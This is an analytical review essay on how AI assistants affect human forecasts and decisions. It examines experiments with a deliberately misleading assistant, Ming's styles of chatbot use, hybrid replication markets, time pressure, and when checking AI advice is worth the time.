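Across all six questions, the group using the bad assistant had the most accurate median forecast. Without the hash rate question, its median was by far the least accurate, and the 95% confidence interval for its error (0.27 to 0.31) was well above the control group's (0.12 to 0.18). On those five questions, the bad assistant improved the average person's accuracy but nearly doubled the error of the group median.

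Both can be true because a few wild guesses can change an average a lot but barely affect a median. Suppose the true value is 100 and five people without advice forecast 80, 90, 105, 120 and 600. Their average error is 111, almost entirely because of the last person, but their median forecast of 105 is off by only 5. Suppose a bad assistant instead leads them to forecast 130, 140, 150, 150 and 160. Their average error falls to 46, but their median forecast of 150 is off by 50.

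Excluding the hash rate question, the control group's average error was 0.67, more than four times its median of 0.15, so a minority of very large errors must have pushed up the average. The bad assistant seems to have prevented many of these errors while making ordinary forecasts less accurate. Its own forecasts were too high on every question, and errors in the same direction don't cancel out when people's answers are combined.

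The paper leaves some doubt about what these medians measure. It describes them as medians of the group's forecasts, but also says the researchers took medians of the outcome variable, which was each person's error. For example, if people forecast 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 and the truth is 100, the median forecast is exactly right, but the median error is ten. If the researchers used people's errors, the figures show that the typical person did worse with the bad assistant, but are only indirect evidence about the combined forecast.

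Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that the effect on group accuracy is unclear, because it changes direction when one question is left out. But they reject the idea that assistants always make a group's forecast worse. The median with the good assistant was slightly better than the control group's in both analyses.

### Why the bad assistant helped

People may have ignored numbers that seemed implausible. Someone told that migrant arrivals will be almost six times what they had in mind may stop trusting the assistant, or move only part of the way towards its forecast. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people who saw advice from two AI systems gave about a third of the weight to their own first judgement. When the only advice came from a personal AI, people moved an average of 41% of the way towards it.

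But moving only part of the way towards very bad advice doesn't protect people enough. If the true number is 100, a person who starts with the right answer and moves 41% of the way towards a forecast that is 471% too high ends up at 293. To avoid this, people would have to distrust extreme numbers much more than ordinary advice. Some may have done so, but the high median error without the hash rate suggests that many were misled.

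Schoenegger and colleagues put more weight on the conversation itself. They suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model may lead people to think harder, whatever the quality of its forecasts. This fits the similar average results for the two assistants, but fits less well with the bad assistant's instructions, which were to admit no uncertainty and present only the evidence for its own view.

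Consulting a chatbot doesn't reliably improve a forecast either. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) had nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Those who then consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Those who instead talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate. A single share price is weak evidence about forecasting in general, because optimistic forecasts turn out to be accurate whenever the price rises far enough. Still, the result counts against the idea that any extra deliberation helps.

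Trimming could also have affected the comparison. The researchers originally planned to trim only the control group's errors. They extended this to every group after finding that extreme errors made the groups differ by up to a thousandfold on some questions. The first version of the paper, which processed the errors differently, gave averages of 0.82 for the control group, 0.63 for the good assistant and 0.60 for the bad one. The groups rank in the same order in both versions, so the revised processing didn't create the main result.

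However, trimming caps large errors, so a group's average depends heavily on how many people reach the cap. On the flights question, the control group's errors had an average of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 1.00, which is almost exactly what would result if 13% of people were at the cap of three and everyone else had an error close to zero. The paper's plots show that most of the bad-assistant group's advantage over the other two groups came from having fewer forecasts at the cap.

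This suggests a simpler explanation, that even a bad assistant gives people a sense of scale. Few people know whether thousands or millions of flights are in operation. A forecast that is 46% too high is poor by professional standards but far better than a guess that is ten or a hundred times too high. Even the bad assistant's worst forecast was less than six times the true value. The control group's chatbot gave no forecasts, so its users had to find the right scale some other way.

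An anchor of this kind would help people whose guesses would otherwise have been far off and harm people who already had roughly the right number. This would explain why the bad assistant improved the average but worsened the median, and why the exchange-rate question was the only one on which people with the bad assistant did worse than the control group. Someone who looks up the current exchange rate already has a good forecast, so a rough sense of scale adds little.

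The experiment can't confirm this explanation because the control group's chatbot was a weaker model than the assistants and also gave no forecasts. A group using GPT-4-Turbo with instructions not to forecast would have separated these two differences. Showing another group a rough range for each answer, without any conversation, would have tested the effect of scale directly.

### Skill and difficulty

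Earlier studies of consultants, call-centre workers, writers and programmers had found that AI helped the weakest performers most. Schoenegger and colleagues expected the same in forecasting, but each assistant helped more and less skilled forecasters almost equally, with differences in benefit of 0.004 and 0.001 on the error scale.

Their test of skill was very short, though. Before the main questions, participants gave the probability that each of three events would happen by the end of the year: US petrol rising above $4 a gallon, an earthquake of magnitude five or more somewhere in the world, and Mike Johnson losing his position as Speaker of the US House. They also estimated the average probability that other participants would give. The researchers ranked people on both tasks and counted the top half as more skilled.

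In the control group, this more skilled half had an average error only 0.06 lower than the other half, a difference that could easily be chance. A test that barely separates good forecasters from poor ones can't show much about which of them benefit more from an assistant. In the first version of the paper, the skilled half had a significantly lower error, and the estimated benefit of the good assistant was 0.09 smaller for them, a difference in the expected direction that could also have been chance.

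The result on difficulty is equally uncertain. A tenth of the control group rated how hard the questions were, and the researchers classed the two rated hardest, migrant arrivals and the hash rate, as hard. Neither assistant helped significantly more or less on these two than on the other four.

With the hash rate question excluded, the bad assistant helped significantly less on hard questions. But that left migrant arrivals as the only hard question, and the bad assistant's own forecast was furthest from the truth on that question. The result may therefore reflect unusually bad advice on one topic, and it is weak evidence of how people use assistants on hard questions in general.

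### Later comparisons with unaided people

Later experiments have included an unaided group, which was missing in 2023, but they used different tasks and had no deliberately bad assistant. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026), teams of four or five baseball fans forecast 34 professional games. The teams discussed each question in a text chat for four and a half minutes. In half the trials, an AI agent followed the conversation, searched the internet and posted relevant facts. It was designed to offer evidence without recommending an answer.

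The agent reduced forecasting teams' average error by 25% on questions about which team would win and by how much. Forecasting teams predicted 76.4% of winners correctly with the agent, up from 60.0% without it. They switched between working with and without the agent after every question, so the improvement is unlikely to come from stronger forecasting teams having more help.

The agent made no reliable difference to forecasts of the total number of runs. The human-only teams were much worse at these questions than at forecasting winners, and Schumann and colleagues suggest that people need some skill of their own before extra information helps them. The evidence for this is weak. When the researchers analysed both kinds of question together, neither the difference between them nor the agent's benefit on winners was quite statistically significant. Most of the researchers work for Unanimous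 AI, which develops this kind of agent.

These results don't show how much the 2023 assistants would have helped or hurt forecasters compared with no AI. The baseball agent gave current facts to a group, whereas GPT-4-Turbo had no recent information and gave numerical forecasts to individuals. Newer models also forecast far more accurately than GPT-4, which by itself had done no better in an earlier forecasting tournament than answering 50% to every question. Schoenegger and colleagues warned that people's contribution might be temporary, as it was in chess, where by their account a human partner made a decisive difference to computers only between about 1994 and 2004.

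*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) offers a closer comparison. In this pilot study, some people forecast real events with a chatbot and others without AI. People who mostly adopted the chatbot's answers were more accurate than those without AI, but a small group who used it to check a guess they had already made were less accurate than those without AI.

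## Three ways of using a chatbot on prediction-market questions

In a July 2026 pilot, Vivienne Ming, a neuroscientist and entrepreneur, identified three groups of chatbot users, one of which did worse than people without AI. She used 30 questions with still-unknown outcomes from Polymarket, a website where people bet real money on events. The questions included whether the oil price would be above a certain level and whether Russia would accept a treaty by a given date. A Polymarket contract pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 30 cents means that traders as a group put the chance at about 30%. The price is a demanding benchmark because people who bet badly lose money.

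The analysis covers 77 people, many of them students at the University of California, Berkeley. They worked in small teams, some without AI and others with one of four models. They saw the questions but not the market prices.

In an interview for UC San Diego's *What Skills Do Humans Need to Become Robot Proof*, Ming said that teams had an hour to make ten predictions, or about six minutes per prediction. She gave the same figure in *Neuroscientist*, an episode of the podcast Into the Impossible. But while the study was still running, she said in Alchemist Accelerator's *How to Use AI to Build Better Thinkers, Teams, & Companies* that people had an hour for 30 questions, or two minutes per question. Perhaps each team answered ten of the 30. Ming thought the time pressure favoured the models, but everyone seems to have had the same hour, so the pilot can't show how much difference the time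 pressure made.

### What the average hides

The table gives Brier scores multiplied by 100. Lower scores are better. The last column shows the error that would produce each score if every forecast missed by the same amount. For example, a score of 14.7 corresponds to missing the outcome by about 38 percentage points every time.

| Forecaster | Brier score × 100 | Equivalent constant miss |
|---|---|---|
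| Unaided people | 14.7 | 38 points |
| Assisted, adopted the model's answer (24 people) | 10.4 | 32 points |
| Assisted, checked a prior guess (9 people) | 31.7 | 56 points |
| Assisted, reasoned back and forth (9 people) | 3.8 | 19 points |
| Models alone | 5.5 | 23 points |
| Polymarket | 3.5 | 19 points |
| Saying 50% every time | 25.0 | 50 points |

Ming calls the three assisted groups automators, validators and cyborgs. Automators asked the model for a forecast and submitted it. Validators already had a guess and used the model to confirm it. Cyborgs proposed an answer, got objections from the model, revised the answer and repeated this several times.

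The average score for all 42 assisted people follows from the table:

(24 × 10.4 + 9 × 31.7 + 9 × 3.8) / 42 ≈ 13.6.

By this average, the assistant helped the group slightly, since unaided people scored 14.7, but people would have done far better to submit the model's forecasts unchanged. Reporting only the average would hide the fact that the nine people who checked a prior guess account for half of the total error. Without them, the assisted average would be 8.6.

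Only the group that reasoned back and forth showed complementarity, with a lower error than both unaided people and the models alone. The other 33 people were in groups that did worse than the models alone.

This includes the people who adopted the model's answers, even though Ming describes them as matching the model. Their score of 10.4 is nearly twice the models' 5.5, so they can't have copied an average model exactly. They may have asked vaguer questions than the researchers did, as people often did in *ChatBench*, or more of them may have had one of the weaker models. They may also have overruled the model on a few questions.

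The people who checked a prior guess would have done better by answering 50% to everything. To score this badly, they had to be confident as well as wrong. Someone who always gives their favoured outcome a 90% chance scores 31.7 if they are right 62% of the time, and would have to be right 83% of the time to match the unaided people's 14.7. One plausible explanation is that people asked for support for their guess, got it, and became surer without becoming more accurate. The executives who consulted ChatGPT about Nvidia's share price also became overconfident.

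### Did the style of use cause the difference?

Ming sorted people into the three styles afterwards rather than assigning them, so the groups may have differed before they used the chatbot. People with strong but mistaken opinions may be more likely to look for confirmation, and they might have scored just as badly without AI. People who argue productively with a model may already be good forecasters. The sorting would be a bigger problem if the scores influenced it, because it would then put the best forecasters in one group.

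Luck could also account for a good part of the differences. If a person forecasts ten questions, giving 95% to one event that doesn't happen adds nine points to their score, which is more than the 6.6-point gap between people who reasoned back and forth with the model and people who adopted its answers.

Averaging over nine people reduces this problem only if their errors are independent. An event that surprised one person would add one point to the group's average, but if three teammates shared the forecast, it would add three. Ming mentions a team of three students who did about as well as the market, so the nine people may amount to as few as three teams. Different teams also forecast some of the same events, and an event that surprised all nine people would add nine points.

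The market's score suggests that most of the questions were not very uncertain. A perfectly calibrated forecaster has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q) on a question with probability q, which equals 0.035 when q is about 4% or 96%. The 30 questions probably varied a lot, and the market may have been lucky, but on average they were about as predictable as an event with a 96% chance. To score well on such questions, people mainly need to recognise that one outcome is very likely and give it a high probability. Unaided people may have lost points by hedging as well as by being wrong.

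This also makes it hard to test another of Ming's claims. In the earlier interview with Alchemist Accelerator, she said that the best human-AI teams did especially well when outcomes were unexpected. But at most one of the 30 questions can have had an outcome that the market rated at 10% or less, because a single such outcome would account for at least 2.7 of the market's 3.5 points.

Ming writes that the people who reasoned back and forth matched or even exceeded the market. On average they did slightly worse, scoring 3.8 against the market's 3.5, but the gap is small enough that "matched" is fair. Some individuals may have beaten the market, though with only ten or so questions each, a few people near its level would do so by chance. Notably, students with no special preparation came this close in an hour, although the models alone, at 5.5, were already most of the way to the market's level.

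Ming calls the results preliminary but statistically robust, and is preparing a preregistered replication. Defining the three styles before seeing any scores would remove one of the main doubts. Randomly assigning people to argue with the assistant or adopt its answers would test more directly whether the style itself matters.

Ming's public accounts often draw a sharper contrast than the published figures. In the pilot, nine of the 42 assisted people, or 21%, reasoned back and forth with the model. Ming put the share at about 10% for UC San Diego, at 5% to 10% on Into the Impossible and at 5% in Worth's *Vivienne Ming Wants to Make You a Cyborg*. She also told Worth that people using the other two styles did worse with AI than without it. In the pilot, that was true of those who checked a prior guess, but the much larger group who adopted the model's answers had about 30% less error than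 unaided people. Ming has a book arguing for reasoning back and forth with AI, and her company, Possibility Sciences, is building a product based on that approach.

### Personal traits and the choice of model

The people who reasoned back and forth were distinguished by perspective-taking (the ability to see things as someone else would), intellectual humility and curiosity. Ming reports that these traits mattered more than raw cognitive ability. This explanation is plausible, since a person has to be willing to hear that a guess is wrong and interested enough to try another. But a comparison involving nine people can't separate the effects of traits that tend to occur together. In Worth, Ming also listed fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which makes the contrast with cognitive ability less clear.

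Ming also concludes that the choice of model mattered little once people were involved. The models' own forecasts improved roughly in line with their benchmark scores, but the forecasts of people using them did not. This is surprising because more than half of the assisted people mostly adopted the model's answers, so their forecasts, at least, should have improved with a better model. Perhaps the models differed too little in accuracy, or 42 people were too few, for the effect to show. She told Alchemist Accelerator that the difference between models was detectable but small.

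The pilot gives some reason to think that people's habits matter, but little reason to dismiss the model's effect. In *ChatBench*, differences between models shrank when people used them but did not disappear.

### An assistant that withholds answers

A separate group used a small open-source model that Ming had trained never to give an answer. It offered context and asked questions instead. Students disliked it, and she recalls them telling it to stop being Socrates and just give them the oil price. But 30% of this group reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21% of those using ordinary models.

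That difference could easily be due to chance. Even if the second group also had 42 people, the difference would be only about 13 people instead of nine. Ming has said in interviews that the share at least doubled, which fits her lower figure of about 10% for ordinary models but not the pilot's 21%.

The model withheld answers, but Ming told Alchemist Accelerator that it was also designed to get teammates to think separately before sharing their ideas. Thinking separately can improve a team's forecast even without AI, because teammates are then less likely to make the same mistakes. Testing an assistant that withheld answers without separating teammates would show which feature helped.

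Withholding answers prevents people from confirming a bad guess with a quick question, but it also takes away the forecasts that made the largest group more accurate than unaided people. If 30% of users reasoned back and forth with the assistant and scored 3.8, while everyone else scored 14.7, as unaided people did, the average would be 11.4. That would be better than the 13.6 for the ordinary assistants but still twice the error of the models alone.

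Ming told Worth that this assistant produced the best average result of any she had measured. The average is the right measure because it includes everyone who received the assistant, whatever their style of using it. If she also assigned teams to assistants at random, the comparison between assistants would be stronger evidence than the differences between the three styles.

### Markets that mix researchers and algorithms

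People and AI can also contribute to a forecast without talking to each other. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes prediction markets in which researchers and simple algorithms both traded on whether published findings would replicate. A finding replicates if a new study using similar methods gets the same result. The markets ran in April 2023 and covered 30 findings, five from each of six fields, whose replication results were not yet public.

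Each algorithm represented a past replication study and traded when a new paper resembled that study on 41 features, such as its statistical evidence and its authors' records. The researchers trained the algorithms, which were not chatbots, on 402 earlier replications. The 97 human traders, who all had or were studying for a PhD, received the papers two days in advance. They had $25 to invest in each of their five markets and could keep their final balance from one of them, chosen at random.

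Traders bought contracts that paid out if the finding replicated, or contracts that paid out if it did not. A standard formula set the price. If traders have bought y contracts for "will replicate" and n for "will not", the price of the first is

e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

where b controls how far each purchase moves the price. With b at 100 and 50 more contracts bought for replication than against it, the price is about 62 cents. The formula counts contracts without regard to who bought them, so an algorithm that trades often can outweigh a person who knows more. Each algorithm had $500, enough to keep trading for all 12 hours. Chakravorti and colleagues tuned the market's settings to balance the two sides.

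The table shows the average absolute error, on a scale from zero to one. A constant forecast of 50% would have an error of 0.5. Three fields had no human-only market.

| Field | Humans only | Hybrid | Algorithms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 0.378 | 0.523 | 0.528 |
| Economics | 0.414 | 0.411 | 0.452 |
| Sociology | 0.536 | 0.424 | 0.472 |
| Political science | – | 0.386 | 0.480 |
| Education | – | 0.488 | 0.458 |
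| Marketing | – | 0.490 | 0.430 |

Hybrid markets had the lowest error in sociology and political science, and almost the same error as human-only markets in economics. Humans did best by a wide margin in psychology, and algorithms did best in marketing and education. Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that hybrid markets consistently matched or outperformed both alternatives, but their psychology result contradicts this.

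Chocolate Lobster (a pseudonym), Huang and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*. Their more serious criticism is that beating the algorithms is weak evidence that a hybrid market works, because the algorithms predicted that all 30 findings would replicate, at prices between about 0.62 and 0.76. They add that five findings per field are too few to rank the markets.

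The pooled results support their doubts. The algorithms predicted that all 30 findings would replicate, and 17 did. The hybrid markets were right 16 times. Brier scores, multiplied by 100, were 24.9 for the algorithms and 24.6 for the hybrids, against 25 for always saying 50%. An earlier prototype, described in *A prototype hybrid prediction market for estimating replicability of published work* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2023), had a similar result. On 12 findings, its hybrid markets had an average error of 0.497, compared with 0.552 for algorithms alone, a difference that could be chance.

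On the 15 findings for which all three kinds of market exist, human-only markets did slightly better, with a Brier score of 24.4 against 25.8 for hybrids and 26.2 for algorithms. Their true score may be better still, because one sociology entry seems to contain a mistake. The published table gives a human-only price of 0.23 but records the prediction as "replicated", which requires a price above 0.5. If the price was really 0.77, the human-only score falls to 20.8, and the human-only error in sociology falls from 0.536 to 0.428, almost the same as the hybrid's.

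The psychology results show how the algorithms may have made the forecasts worse. For one finding that failed to replicate, the human-only market's price was 0.17, close to the truth. The algorithms alone put it at 0.71, and the hybrid market finished at 0.57, on the wrong side of 0.5. Across the 15 findings, the hybrid was wrong on four that the human-only market got right, and the algorithms were wrong on all four. The hybrid was right on only one or two that the human-only market got wrong, depending on how we treat the doubtful sociology entry.

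In Ming's pilot, the models forecast much better than unaided people, and most people who used the models forecast less accurately than the models alone. In the psychology markets, by contrast, people forecast better than the algorithms, and adding the algorithms seems to have removed most of that advantage.

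## What a time limit changes

In an experiment with 393 people, Zhi, Kumar and Lee varied the time limit and when participants could use a chatbot (*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, 2026). The 2022 reading experiment did not vary the time limit, and Ming's pilot seems not to have either.

### Starting with the chatbot or without it

Participants played members of a city council. A company had contaminated the town's water and was offering to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits and future claims. Participants wrote an essay justifying their decision, using seven documents, including a leaked estimate of the clean-up costs, a campaign group's pamphlet and an irrelevant interview with the company's founder. They had either 10 or 30 minutes. In a pilot with no limit, people took 20 minutes on average.

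The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and had all the documents in its input. The researchers randomly assigned people to have the chatbot for the first third of the time, the last third, the whole time or not at all.

An essay earned a point for each valid argument on a fixed list, each reference to a document and each comment on whether a source was trustworthy. It lost a point for each invention, repetition or writing error. A language model marked the essays, and one of the researchers checked its marking for a sample of 100 participants. Afterwards, participants summarised the documents from memory, for up to seven points.

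| Chatbot available | Essay, 10 minutes | Essay, 30 minutes | Recall, 10 minutes | Recall, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays when they had ten minutes and worse ones when they had thirty. The effect of the chatbot's timing clearly depended on the time available, but the evidence for differences between individual groups is weaker. At ten minutes, the groups with early and continuous access scored higher than the group with late access, but their lead over the group with no chatbot could be due to chance. At thirty minutes, no two groups differed significantly in their essay scores.

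Combining groups makes the pattern clearer. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, the two groups that started with the chatbot scored 1.3 points higher than the other two at ten minutes and 1.2 points lower at thirty. Each gap is about three times its standard error, but this grouping is easier to justify after seeing the results.

People who started with the chatbot seem to have stopped looking for more arguments. Compared with the ten-minute groups, people with thirty minutes and no chatbot wrote 2.1 more arguments that weren't in any chatbot reply, and those with late access wrote 1.8 more. The increase was only 0.3 with early access and 0.1 with continuous access. The chatbot's mistakes probably don't explain the weaker essays at thirty minutes, because the researchers never saw it misrepresent a document in their tests.

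People with continuous access to the chatbot for thirty minutes also consulted fewer documents while writing than people without it (2.4 against 3.6), and remembered significantly less. That would be a handicap with a less reliable assistant, because people who hardly know the documents have little to check its claims against.

They didn't use everything the chatbot gave them either. Its replies to them contained an average of 6.7 valid arguments, but their essays contained only 4.4. The experiment included no essays written by the chatbot alone, so it can't test for complementarity.

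Late access was little use to people with ten minutes. They had the chatbot for only the last three minutes and twenty seconds, and 38% said they used it little or not at all. With thirty minutes, late access produced essays that scored as well as those written without the chatbot and were more balanced. The numbers of arguments for and against the company's offer differed by 3.4, compared with 4.4 without the chatbot. Some people had asked the chatbot for pros and cons and added points for the side they had neglected.

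These results come from one scenario, and the score rewards the number of arguments more than the soundness of the decision.

### Advice before or after a first answer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) measured how time pressure affects overreliance. Its 316 participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a set of logical rules to the aliens' symptoms. The best medicine earned one point and a second-best medicine earned half a point.

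One group saw a simulated AI's recommendation, with a one-line reason, alongside the puzzle. A second group answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. A third got a random mixture of the two, and a smaller fourth group had no AI. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so it scored 70% by itself.

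All participants had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as possible. Half also saw a countdown for the session and a 60-second timer for each puzzle. The puzzle timer turned red at zero, but participants could continue working. In the table, overreliance includes adopting a second-best recommendation.

| Recommendation | Timers | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
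| None | No | 66% | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 51% | 44 | – |
| With the puzzle | No | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| With the puzzle | Yes | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| After a first answer | No | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| After a first answer | Yes | 76% | 55 | 44% |

When the recommendation came with the puzzle, the timers raised overreliance by 18 points but lowered accuracy by only three, presumably because people also accepted more good advice. Without AI, the timers lowered accuracy by 15 points, so the AI's help added 23 points to accuracy with the timers and 11 without them.

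Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation limited overreliance under the timers, but it took 14 seconds longer per puzzle and didn't make people reliably more accurate. At the speeds and accuracies in the table, people working with timers would earn about 22 points in 20 minutes if they saw the recommendation immediately, 17 if they answered first and 14 without AI. Answering first would make more sense if a wrong prescription did serious harm.

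The rise in overreliance is somewhat uncertain, because an earlier experiment by the same team found no significant increase. In that experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. However, people who had worked with a timer kept up their faster pace after it disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared doctors who consulted a version of GPT-4 before answering with doctors who answered first. They gave 70 doctors an hour to work through as many written cases as they could, and told them to put quality first. Doctors who consulted the model from the start scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing its analysis and 82% afterwards. The model alone scored 87%. The three-point difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but doctors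 who started with the model did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

Answering before consulting the model may have made its advice less useful. Doctors pasted their own answers into the chat, and in the transcripts these seemed to influence the model's analysis, which was meant to be independent. Asking the model in a separate chat would avoid this.

People helped by a stronger model can also do worse than the model alone, even when it rarely misleads them. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians included the right diagnosis in their top three in 37.2% of kidney cases without GPT-5 and 57.5% with it, while GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. Its advice seldom turned a correct first answer into a wrong one, so the clinicians probably did worse than GPT-5 mainly because they didn't adopt its correct advice.

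### When checking is worth the time

An assistant takes up time as well as saving it. Minutes spent writing questions and reading replies can't be spent thinking or checking a source. Waiting for replies can matter too. *Late but Valuable* (2026) tested a model with a deadline of 2.1 seconds. Answers produced without reasoning nearly always arrived in time. Answers with the most reasoning offered about ten times as much benefit, but all arrived late.

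Longer replies aren't necessarily worth the time they take to read. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues found in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) that explanations made people follow an AI's predictions more often, whether the predictions were right or wrong, but didn't make people more accurate than the prediction alone did.

An example with invented figures shows when checking is worthwhile. Someone has ten minutes to answer questions worth one point each. Asking the assistant and reading its reply takes one minute, and its answer is right 70% of the time. Checking the claim behind an answer takes two minutes. A check corrects a wrong answer 80% of the time and never spoils a right one. Each check therefore adds an average of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 points.

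| Situation | Expected score without checks | Expected score with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Four questions | 2.8 | 3.5 (three checks) |
| As many questions as time allows | 7.0 | 3.1 (every answer checked) |
| As many as time allows, losing two points per wrong answer | 1.0 | 2.7 (every answer checked) |

With four questions, the person has six minutes left after asking the assistant about all of them, and loses nothing by using that time for three checks. If each reply took two minutes to read, the person would have time for only one check, and the expected score would fall to 3.0.

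When there are always more questions to answer, someone who skips a two-minute check can use the time to earn an average of 1.4 points on two new questions. In this example, checking is worthwhile only if each wrong answer loses more than about 1.4 points.

More generally, a check is worth making when

e × d × v > c × m,

where e is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check corrects it, v is the value of the correction, c is the number of minutes the check takes, and m is the value of a minute spent on the best alternative. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) adds the cost of putting mistakes right, because in its model a person who finds an error must redo the task. If that took three minutes in the example, each check would use an average of 2 + 0.24 × 3 = 2.7 minutes.

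*Counting the Bandages* (2026) applied similar reasoning to AI models that reviewed drafts written by another AI. Each lookup took three minutes, nine lookups covered the whole draft, and a missed error wasted ten hours. Checking everything therefore saved time on average if the chance of an error was above 27/600, or 4.5%.

Checking part of a draft can be worthwhile at error rates too low to justify checking all of it. In that experiment, a single lookup caught 32% of the errors, so it was worthwhile if the chance of an error exceeded 3/(0.32 × 600), or about 1.6%. Doing the other eight as well was worthwhile only above about 5.9%. Yet in 96% of reviews, the models made either no lookups or all nine. People may behave differently, but someone short of time could also check only the most doubtful claim.

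### Deadlines, pay for speed and too much to read

Researchers use "time pressure" to describe several situations. With a cut-off, work stops at a fixed time. With pay for speed, people earn less for each extra minute they take, even if they are free to continue. With too much to read, people must skip some of the material, however quickly they decide.

A hard time limit can make people rely more on advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology professionals estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first unaided and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The weight they gave the AI rose from 0.41 without a time limit to 0.48 with a ten-second limit. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement about whether the percentage was above 25% in 19 of 280 cases with the limit and 19 of 280 without it. But the average error in those cases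 was 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without it. Nineteen cases per condition are too few to be sure that the limit made the errors larger, but counting only right and wrong answers would have hidden the difference.

A time limit can also make people follow the AI less. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues in which this usually happened when people had already answered and had less time to reconsider. Perhaps people in a hurry choose whichever answer takes the least effort, which may be the AI's if they see it first, or their own if they have already given one.

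A time limit can make help more valuable simply because people do worse on their own under one. In *The PERFORM Study*, trainee doctors' accuracy fell from 73% without a time limit to 50% with one, or to 57% after adjusting for question difficulty. Language models' accuracy fell less, from 77% to 68%.

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) found a similar pattern when 129 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The published averages imply that an automated aid raised accuracy from 63% to 78% for people who saw the faces for two seconds, and from 68% to 80% for those who saw them for ten. The aid alone was right 92% of the time. However, people had unlimited time to answer, and the photographs disappeared before the advice arrived, so they couldn't check the advice against them as readers can when they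 still have the text.

There is less evidence about paying people for speed. Swaroop and colleagues came closest to testing it by asking people to treat as many aliens as possible and giving $3 to the best performer in each group. But people with and without timers had the same incentive, so the comparison measures only the effect of the timers. The worked example suggests that paying for each correct answer would discourage checking even without a deadline. Testing this would mean paying some people for the number of correct answers and others for the percentage correct, under the same deadline.

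Zhi and colleagues gave people a hard cut-off and too much to read in the time. People with ten minutes and early access to the chatbot used it most often to summarise the documents. The advantage of having summaries should carry over to other tasks with a lot of reading, such as the long stories in the 2022 experiment, but not to a short puzzle with everything on screen. The finding of weaker essays at thirty minutes may not carry over to puzzles either. Without timers, people in the alien experiment scored higher with an immediate recommendation than with no AI.

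Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists' time pressure usually comes from the number of cases waiting rather than from a countdown. A minute spent checking one case then leaves a minute less for the next, as in the example where there are always more questions to answer.

More time can reduce people's reliance on bad advice without eliminating it. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), 47 people predicted whether students would pass a course after seeing an AI's prediction, which the researchers sometimes reversed to make it wrong. People disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had ten seconds and 67% when they had 25 seconds.

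A second experiment, with 479 people, gave some of them 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. This didn't improve their overall accuracy. When low-confidence predictions were wrong, people who also saw that the AI's confidence was low answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% in the other assisted groups. People without AI help who had 25 seconds were right 62% of the time.

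## Experiments that plant wrong answers

*Deciding Fast and Slow* tested how people respond to wrong advice by reversing some of an AI's predictions. In experiments with chatbots, researchers now often produce wrong answers by writing them in advance, instructing a model to mislead people, or choosing questions that a model reliably gets wrong.

Planting errors solves two problems. First, accurate models make too few mistakes to study. Someone who asks 20 questions of a model that is right 95% of the time will see one wrong answer on average. Second, models' natural mistakes tend to fall on questions that people also find hard, as in the data of Shi and colleagues, so people's poor results on those questions are only partly due to the advice. If researchers choose at random which questions get a wrong answer, the questions with right and wrong advice are equally hard on average, and any systematic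 difference in people's accuracy comes from the advice.

In these experiments, the total score means little because it depends on how many errors the researchers planted. The useful results are people's accuracy after right advice and their accuracy after wrong advice. The accounting identity uses these two figures to give a rough estimate of people's total score with an assistant of any accuracy.

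### Sensitivity and bias

People can reject more wrong answers either by getting better at recognising them or by rejecting more answers of every kind. Signal detection theory separates the two. Sensitivity is the ability to tell right advice from wrong, and response bias is a general readiness to accept or reject advice. Both depend on H, the share of right answers a person accepts, and F, the share of wrong answers the person accepts, which is overreliance:

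sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Sensitivity is zero when someone accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Bias is negative when someone leans towards accepting and positive when they lean towards rejecting.

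Suppose three people each get 100 answers to two-option questions, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong.

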